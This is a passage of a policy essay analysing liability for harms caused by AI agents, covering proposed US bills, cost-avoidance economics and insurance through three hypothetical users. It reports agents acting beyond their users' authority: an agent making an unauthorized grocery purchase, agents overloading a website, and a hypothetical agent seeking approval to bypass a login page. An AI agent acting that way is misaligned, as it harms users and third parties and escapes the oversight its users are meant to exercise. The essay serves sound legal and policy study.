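Dana has more to lose from § 302 than George does in the boat case, because George already owes the buyer a refund. If a jury assigned Dana a third of the fault for the review, she would owe $5,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. If the developer was insolvent and the review resulted from a defect, she might also have to pay the developer's $10,000.

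A court could avoid the worst results, since "may be held liable" arguably gives the judge a choice. It could also reason that Congress wanted to help people harmed by AI and would not have made a child cover a software company's liability. Neither argument is certain to succeed. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, repeats the stand-in rule without exempting people who use AI at home.

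Some states similarly hold shops liable for a defective product if its manufacturer is bankrupt or out of reach. The bill's rule may be based on this one, because Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state legislation. The rule is reasonable for a shop, which chooses its suppliers, profits from each sale and can buy insurance, but none of this is true of Maya. Limiting § 302 to people who supply AI systems to others would solve the problem.

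Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, would go much further and shield the end users of AI from negligence claims, partly because AI models are complex and unpredictable. This would protect Maya and George, who cannot supervise an agent. It seems too generous to Dana, who had to read only one review. If the provider also had a defense, the builder would bear the whole $15,000.

### The AI AGENT Act

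Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a draft of this bill in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21. It is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It is mostly a competition bill, meant to stop large websites from blocking other companies' AI agents.

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would let anyone who uses a large online platform (one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers) appoint a "custodial user agent" as an "authorized representative." The agent could shop, post and change account settings there on the same terms as the user. Its provider would first have to register with the FTC.

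The agent would owe its user several duties. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records, and get express permission before passing its authority to another company's agent. The provider could not remove these duties through its terms or by asking the user to consent.

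The draft places these duties on the agent, but software cannot pay a fine, so the draft also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. For enforcement, it attributes an agent's violations to the provider if there is "a pattern or practice" of them. One terrible hotel booking would probably not be enough, but the same fault in thousands of accounts would be. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine.

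George could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not let him sue. The FTC can ask a court to order refunds when a company breaks a rule of this kind, as it can when a company bills parents unfairly. George's refund would therefore depend on whether the FTC chose to take up the problem.

#### Does it settle who is bound and who pays?

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an AI agent legally binds its user, or how sellers, users, platforms and providers should divide the loss from an unauthorized deal. In the firm's example, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected.

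The term "authorized representative" would help a hotel argue that an agent had authority to act for its user. A user who formally appoints an agent through the hotel site's own interface gives the hotel much stronger evidence of that authority than a working card number does. But courts would still have to work out the consequences from existing law.

The draft instead tells federal agencies to form a working group on harm from agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake." The group would develop proposals to protect businesses and the government. Users are not on that list, although George lost more money than the supplement company did.

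Outsiders would also gain little. Large platforms could limit how often an agent sends them requests and charge for heavier use, which might prevent an overload like the one Maya's agent caused. But the small seller's website would not qualify, because it has fewer than 50 million customers. In a negligence lawsuit, the seller could cite the duty of prudence as evidence of how a careful agent behaves, but the economic loss rule would still be an obstacle.

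The definition of a provider also includes a user who operates an agent on her own behalf. Someone who runs a free program such as OpenClaw on her own computer might have to register with the FTC before the program could use these interfaces, and she would become responsible for making the agent loyal to herself.

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that the bill depends on some arrangements that do not exist yet, including protections for privacy and security.

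#### Is the agent a kind of guardian?

*AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes agents that behave in a "fiduciary-like manner." The bill's duties of loyalty, prudence and record-keeping, and its limits on delegation, resemble a conservator's. The draft would be stricter than guardianship law in one respect, because a court can approve a conservator's conflict of interest, while a user could not consent to his agent's.

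But the agent would report only to its user, while a conservator reports to a judge. Real-time records are useful to Dana if she chooses to read them, but George cannot understand them, and the draft doesn't require anyone to send his daughter a copy. She would need a power of attorney or a court appointment to ask for them on his behalf.

The draft also contains no rule for children or for adults who lose capacity, apart from leaving the federal law on children's online privacy unchanged. It gives every user of a large platform, whatever their age, the right to appoint an agent, but the agent gets no more access than the user has. Maya can therefore appoint an agent on a large platform only if it allows twelve-year-olds.

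George's main safeguard is his right to revoke the agent's authority, but he can no longer use it sensibly. His authorization does not expire after a set time or end when he loses capacity.

Two of the agent's duties could also conflict. If George asks for another $1,400 of supplements, ordering them may cause him foreseeable harm, but not ordering them would go against his instructions. The draft forbids managing his purchases in a harmful way, so refusing the order is probably safer for the provider. A conservator can also refuse, but only after a judge has heard evidence about George. The draft would leave the decision to a company, which might just as readily refuse a healthy man's unusual purchase.

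### Making careful developers pay: the CLAIM Act

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before anyone introduces a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

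Removing the developer's best defense would help the small seller and the builder, who cannot see how a company trained or tested its agent. But it would leave open what the victim has to prove about the agent itself. If the victim has to show that the agent did something a careful person would not have done, the rule would resemble an employer's liability for an employee. If the victim has to show only that the agent caused harm, the developer would pay even if the small seller's website had given no sign of trouble.

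The first version seems better for ordinary errands. Any successful agent will sometimes cost somebody money, for example by finding its user a cheaper plumber, and no law should compensate the plumber who lost the job. If the definition of harm excludes purely financial loss, neither the seller nor the builder gains much.

The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would cover deployers as well as developers. Both would have a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), which describes the draft as a move toward product liability for AI.

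The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in liability claims involving AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced this bill by October 1, 2026. It would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

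Users could face prosecution under the bill, so it matters what a defendant has to know. Roll Call reports that when Hawley announced the bill, he described it as making companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, which is easier to prove than an intention to hack but harder to prove than carelessness. Stanciuc instead describes developers as liable for failing to put "reasonable limits" on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence.

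Maya would probably not be liable under a recklessness test because, even if overloading a website counted as hacking, she did not know that her agent was likely to do it. The seller would have a better case if the agent had told her that the site was failing and she had ordered it to continue. George's agent did not hack anything, and it would be hard to prove that he consciously ignored a risk he could not understand.

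Dana's habits are riskier for her under this bill. Suppose her agent asked for permission to get around a hotel's login page, and she approved without reading. She would not know what the request said, but she would know that she was approving it blindly. A court might call that reckless if earlier prompts had alerted her to the danger. It would be harsh to treat her as a criminal for a habit that the provider's prompts encouraged, and prosecutors should have to prove that she knew what kind of act she was approving.

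The bill would do nothing about the review, the boat or the supplements, because none of these losses involved hacking.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills for legislators to copy. Neither has any force until a legislature passes it.

The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, is written for the states. It would classify the most capable general-purpose AI models as products, even when they are supplied as a service, and treat their developers as manufacturers. It would also treat a model's harmful output as part of the product, in an attempt to remove the distinction the judge drew in *Garcia* between a chatbot's design and its words. This clause would help the builder, whose loss came from words, although a developer could still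 raise a free-speech defense.

The bill's test of human control is its most useful idea for these cases. A court would ask whether a person could understand the model's actions and stop them in time. A control that people cannot use "under realistic operational conditions" would not protect the developer. Dana's lawyer could cite the experiments in which people approved dangerous commands after dozens of harmless prompts. George's lawyer could argue that for a product sold to older adults, realistic conditions include some users who can no longer supervise it.

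Developers would have to keep testing results and logs for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Developers also could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own, a defense California already bars.

However, the bill leaves the rest of each state's product liability law in place, including the economic loss rule in most states, so it would classify the agent as a product without letting the small seller recover lost sales. The AI LEAD Act is much stronger on this point because it defines harm to include financial injury.

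It also covers users because, like the AI LEAD Act, it counts people who use AI for themselves as deployers. If a defective model causes harm, each deployer in its "value chain" is jointly and severally liable to the extent that their own acts were a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause. This is fairer than making Maya stand in for a bankrupt company, because she would pay only for harm she helped cause. But she could be liable even if she had not been careless. If her agent physically injured someone, the victim might collect all the damages from her, leaving her to recover the developer's share.

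The second bill, summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, with no need to prove a defect. It would apply if an event, or a series of events within 12 months, kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, causes $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It exempts end users. The property damage threshold is about 23,000 times the total loss in the three cases, so the bill would not affect them.

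### Objections to the bills

At the September hearing, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried more about falling behind China than about liability. Roll Call reports that Senator Joni Ernst said the United States must keep innovating, and that Senator Rick Scott made a similar argument. The AI LEAD Act would also apply to foreign developers who sell in the United States, so it would not put American companies at a disadvantage there. They could be at a disadvantage in countries with weaker rules if the cost of American lawsuits slowed their research.

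OpenAI has not opposed federal legislation in general. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work on a law that "materially raises the safety bar." AI executives who met Trump in September signed a statement that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. Trump called the commitment "morally binding," but nobody can sue to enforce a moral commitment. OpenAI has also argued in court that ChatGPT is not a product.

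A more practical objection is that the developer may not be the right company to hold liable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility could be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the business that customized it and the user who gave it a task. Open models make this harder. If a hobbyist downloads one and connects it to her bank account, the developer cannot monitor or stop what happens next. The CLAIM Act would make careful developers pay, which is much easier to defend for companies that still run the agent.

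Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield AI developers from some liability when licensed professionals such as doctors use their AI, unless the developers were reckless or deliberately did wrong, according to NBC News.

The bills also contain no rule to stop providers from avoiding liability by closing the accounts of older or confused users.

### The proposals and the three cases

This table shows who would pay under each proposal that could become law in the United States. It covers only new claims, so Maya could still cancel her tickets and George could still try to return his supplements.

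| Proposal | Maya | George | Dana | Older doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act** (Senate bill) | The developer pays the seller if the agent was defective and the seller can sue; Maya might pay if the developer is missing | The developer may repay the supplements and the boat's buyer if a defect caused the losses | The developer may pay the builder; Dana might pay if the developer is missing | Follows product liability; drops the economic loss rule; gives children and people without capacity more time to sue |
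| **AI AGENT Act** (Senate bill) | Nobody new pays the seller | The FTC might obtain a refund if many users had the same problem | The FTC might obtain a refund for the trip; nobody new pays the builder | Borrows a guardian's duties; leaves apparent authority and capacity unsettled |
| **CLAIM Act** (House discussion draft) | The developer pays the seller if the law covers lost sales | The developer may pay the boat's buyer | The developer pays the builder if the law covers his lost work | Removes the defense of reasonable care |
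| **AI Agent Accountability Act** (Senate bill) | The developer may pay if the overload counts as hacking; Maya pays only if she was reckless | Nobody new pays | Nobody new pays | Relaxes the intent requirement in hacking law |
| **Frontier AI Product Liability Act** (model state bill) | Probably nobody new pays | Probably nobody new pays | Probably nobody new pays | Treats AI models as products; keeps the economic loss rule |
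| **Catastrophic harm bill** (model bill) | Nobody new pays | Nobody new pays | Nobody new pays | Extends strict liability for unusually dangerous activities |

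## Which allocation of liability would prevent the most harm?

Most of the proposed laws would move losses from victims to companies. That compensates victims, but it prevents harm only if the company that pays could have acted to avoid it. Economists who study accident law therefore look for the rule that leads people to take the precautions worth their cost.

### The cheapest avoider

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued that whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply should bear it. If a $10 guard on a saw prevents the same injuries as $200 of training for each buyer, the manufacturer should pay for the injuries, because it will then fit the guard.

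Courts seldom know how much accidents cost or how much it would cost to avoid them. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that a court decide only who is best placed to compare these costs and act on the comparison. For AI agents that will often be the provider, which can count how often its agents overload websites, whereas a parent sees only one agent.

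The following invented figures show the expected yearly loss per user, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its dollar amount. They assume that a child's agent has a 2 percent chance each year of costing a small seller $8,000, and that an inattentive adult's agent has a 1 percent chance of costing a builder $15,000.

| | Cost of precaution | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
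| **Maya:** nobody does anything | $0 | $160 | $160 |
| **Maya:** a parent monitors the agent, halving the risk | $300 | $80 | $380 |
| **Maya:** the provider limits repeated requests, cutting the risk to 0.4% | $5 | $32 | $37 |
| **Dana:** nobody does anything | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| **Dana:** she reads public posts before they go out, removing 80% of the risk | $40 | $30 | $70 |
| **Dana:** the provider adds a check on posts, halving the risk | $30 | $75 | $105 |
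| **Dana:** both | $70 | $15 | $85 |

On these figures the provider is the cheapest avoider in Maya's case, and Dana is in her own.

Maya's result is hard to overturn. Even if monitoring cost her parent nothing, the expected loss would still be $80, more than twice the provider's total. The result changes only if the limits are expensive. If they slowed agents enough to cost each family $130 a year in missed tickets and wasted time, the provider's total would be $167, slightly more than the cost of doing nothing.

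Dana's result is much more fragile. If she caught half of the false posts instead of 80 percent, the total for reading would rise from $70 to $115, and the provider would become the cheapest avoider. Catching only half is quite possible, given how many dangerous commands people approved in Anthropic's experiment, though a false story about her own kitchen is easier to spot than a bad line of code.

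The idea of a single cheapest avoider also assumes that either party can prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. Dana and the provider can each only reduce the risk. If the provider's check cost $10 instead of $30, the cheapest option would be for both to take care, at a total of $65. A rule that made the provider pay for everything would then give Dana no reason to read. Dividing the loss by fault, as the jury did in *Benavides*, can give both a reason to take care.

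### Negligence or strict liability?

Economists write the total cost of a risky activity as:

x + p(x)h

Here x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. With the provider's limits in place, Maya's agent costs $5 + (0.004 × $8,000) = $37.

Under strict liability, the provider pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. Under negligence, a court has to work out that level and make the provider pay if it took less care. If the court gets the level right, the provider will in theory take the same care as under strict liability, since it would rather spend $5 than owe an expected $160.

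Negligence and strict liability differ in how much people use the product, as Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose a family values an agent for its daughter at $20 a year, and the provider's only costs are care and liability. Under negligence, a careful provider owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so small sellers bear the remaining $32 in losses. The provider can charge $5 to cover its care, and the family buys an agent that costs everyone together $37. Under strict liability, the price would be $37 and the family would not buy it. A court could not easily reach the same result through negligence, because it would have to decide how many ticket searches are too many.

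Under strict liability, victims who always receive compensation have less reason to protect themselves. The small seller could ask its web host to block any visitor who reloads a page hundreds of times. This might be cheap and would stop every company's agents at once, and the builder has no comparable precaution. A defense for the victim's own carelessness would preserve the seller's incentive to act.

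Shavell concludes that the choice depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Nobody wants small businesses to sell fewer tickets or build fewer kitchens to avoid AI agents, so this consideration favors strict liability for providers.

American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) calls the second requirement a serious policy mistake. For AI agents, that requirement would weaken the legal case for strict liability as more people used agents and the total harm grew.

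### When the threat of liability does not work

These arguments assume that the person who owes the money can pay it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. He treats the liability as $30,000 because he cannot lose more than he has, so he will probably take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. He also has little reason to buy full insurance, since seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses he would never bear.

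Shavell also shows that this problem is somewhat less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose Maya has $300 in savings and could turn on the request limits herself for $5 a year. Under strict liability, the limits would reduce her chance of losing the $300 from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, which is worth $4.80 to her, so she would leave them off. Under negligence, turning them on would free her from liability altogether, which is worth $6, so she would do it. If she had only $100, she would leave them off under either rule.

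Few twelve-year-olds think this way, and George cannot. Holding him to the standard of a healthy adult makes him pay but doesn't make him more careful, although knowing he could be held liable might influence the settings he chooses while he is well.

Companies can be judgment-proof too. For example, a startup might have $50,000 in the bank and 20,000 users like Maya. Without limits, its agents would cause an expected $3.2 million of losses a year. The limits would cost the startup $100,000, while bankruptcy would cost it only the $50,000 it has. A small company that builds an agent on somebody else's model could be in this position, though OpenAI and Meta are not.

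One remedy is to make someone else pay, as the law makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work. This reduces risk only if that party has money and can control whoever causes the harm. Another is for a regulator to require the limits directly, which works even on a company with no assets, if the regulator knows which ones to require.

### Applying the test to AI companies

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses this kind of economic reasoning to argue that developers should generally be strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. The argument is strongest for victims who never chose to deal with an agent. Leaving the loss with them would prevent no harm, because they cannot adjust to a risk they don't know about.

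People who use an agent would be liable only for negligence. They would owe more care the more freely they chose the agent and the better they understood it. Maya and George would therefore owe very little care, while Dana would owe more, at least for a post whose full text was on her screen.

Herbosch makes an exception to strict liability when the harm results from a user's informed and voluntary decision. The exception is sensible, but a provider could try to avoid liability by showing users more warnings and calling them informed. Courts would have to consider what an ordinary user would have understood, regardless of how much text the provider displayed.

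Another exception covers products that benefit people who don't pay for them. Self-driving cars may make the roads safer for cyclists, but their makers can't charge cyclists for that benefit. If the makers had to pay for every accident, they might build too few cars, so Herbosch would spread part of the loss across society through compulsory insurance or subsidies. This exception barely applies to the three cases, because a shopping agent mostly benefits the shopper.

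Herbosch thinks courts could get closer to this result without a new system of liability. They could treat inadequate training of a model as a manufacturing defect, for which the maker pays even if it was careful. When looking for a safer alternative design, they could also ask whether a human should have done the job. Neither change would help the small seller or the builder much unless courts also relaxed the economic loss rule.

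In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) agrees that developers can often prevent harm most cheaply. They control the agent's design, training and safeguards, while most users lack the expertise to change them.

The report's main concern is that rules on shared fault will let developers escape liability. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a person who is even 1 percent to blame for her own loss can recover nothing in a negligence claim. In February 2025, OpenAI's early agent Operator spent $31.43 of the reporter Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without his permission, after he logged it into his grocery account. If logging it in was slightly careless, he would bear the whole loss in those places, and OpenAI would have less reason to fix the fault. Haykel suggests presuming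 the developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or the industry's best practices, unless the developer can prove otherwise.

Haykel also considers giving developers immunity in exchange for outside audits. One version would block claims only from people who chose to use the agent. The builder could still sue, but George could not, even though he chose his agent before he became ill.

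### What the calculations leave out

The figures in the table count every dollar lost equally, no matter who loses it. Shavell's 1980 comparison explicitly leaves out who bears risk, how costs and benefits are distributed, and the cost of lawsuits. A $15,000 loss would barely affect a provider but might put a builder out of business. A rule could therefore produce the right amount of care and still leave the builder ruined by an accident that was too expensive to prevent.

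Under this test, people who did nothing wrong can also be liable. If the builder could catch most false reviews by spending $20 a year on a service that watches for his name, he might be the cheapest avoider, but most people would find it unfair to leave him with the loss for that reason. Careful providers can make a similar complaint about strict liability. Their complaint is weaker, because they chose to sell the agent and can include the risk in its price.

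The test also omits privacy. The $300 for monitoring Maya's agent might cover her parent's time, but it leaves out the privacy she loses when a parent reads everything she asks. Scanning users' messages for signs of dementia would also look cheap, because the test ignores how much people would resent it.

The most worrying omission is what users like George lose if a provider closes their accounts to avoid claims. Suppose, again with invented figures, that he pays $240 a year for an agent worth $3,000 a year to him because it helps him live at home. If the provider expects each user like him to cause $300 a year in claims, it gains $60 by closing his account, while he loses $2,760. It could charge him more, but then people would pay extra for being ill. Lawmakers could forbid providers to close accounts because of a diagnosis, but they would have to decide who pays the $300 in claims.

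### Does anyone have insurance for this?

A standard American home insurance policy pays if someone in the household, including a child, accidentally injures a person or damages property. It would probably cover Maya if she knocked over a pedestrian with her bicycle. It probably would not cover the small seller's lost sales, because they are neither an injury nor property damage. George's policy would probably not cover the boat either, since nobody damaged it.

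Dana has a better chance. Insurers often sell cover for defamation as an optional addition to a home policy. It usually excludes statements the customer knew were false, but Dana did not know what the review said. If she had bought this option, her insurer might have to pay her share of the builder's loss.

Insurers are reducing businesses' cover for AI risks. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies called CG 40 47. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big I, a trade association for insurance agents, its definition of generative AI includes any trained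 system that can create content or responses. The models behind AI agents easily meet that definition.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), says insurers are "moving very quickly to limit this exposure." AI exclusions may also reach companies that only use another firm's AI. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a prediction that the exclusions will have a "broad sweep" when businesses make claims, because the definitions do not separate a company's own tools from services it buys.

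These exclusions do not apply to home policies, but they could still hurt the people in the three cases. A small provider without insurance can pay the builder only from its own assets, so it is more likely to be judgment-proof.

Cyber or property policies may still cover business interruptions involving AI (Jones Day, 2026), so the small seller might recover some of its $8,000 from its own insurer if it had bought such a policy. The law firm Fenwick compares the change to cyber risk, where insurers also moved from saying nothing to stating what they would cover.

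Insuring AI agents is difficult partly because nobody knows what to charge. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, explains that agents leave little record of what they did and why, and can behave differently in the same situation. Better logs would help insurers as well as victims.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A legislature could require insurance, as most states do for cars. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes a person with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to lose only $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of about $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm he can expect to cause. He is then more likely to give up the activity if it isn't worth the risk. A parent who had to insure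 a child's AI agent might wait until the child was older before allowing one.

Insurance can make people more careful if the insurer can check their precautions and charge careful customers less. Otherwise it makes them less careful, because somebody else will pay. An insurer could test whether a provider's agents limit repeated requests, but it could hardly check whether Dana reads her posts. Compulsory insurance therefore makes more sense for providers than for users. Requiring it of providers instead of users would also avoid another problem Shavell identifies, that people with little money may be unable to afford the premium for an activity worth its risks.

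Insurance of this kind pays only when someone is liable. Haykel also considers no-fault funds, which pay victims without deciding who was to blame. The American fund for vaccine injuries, financed by the industry, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. A similar fund could pay the small seller once the seller proved that an AI agent had caused the loss, even if no one found out whose agent it was.

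The fund has serious disadvantages. Nobody has enough data on agents' mistakes to set the contributions. If joining is voluntary, the safest companies may stay out to avoid paying for the others. And a company that knows the fund will pay may spend less on safety.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund deals with the last problem by compensating victims when the polluter does not, then trying to recover the money from the polluter. This could work well for AI agents that identify their provider. For free software running on a user's own computer, there may be no company to pursue, so a closer model would be the public funds that Shavell describes in New York and New Jersey, which helped victims of car accidents when the driver at fault could not pay.

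Haykel recommends that the federal government start collecting reports of agents' failures, and suggests trying a small fund first, for example one that covers unauthorized payments above a minimum amount. Such a fund might help some users whose agents overspend. It would pay nothing to the small seller or the builder, because neither lost money through a payment.
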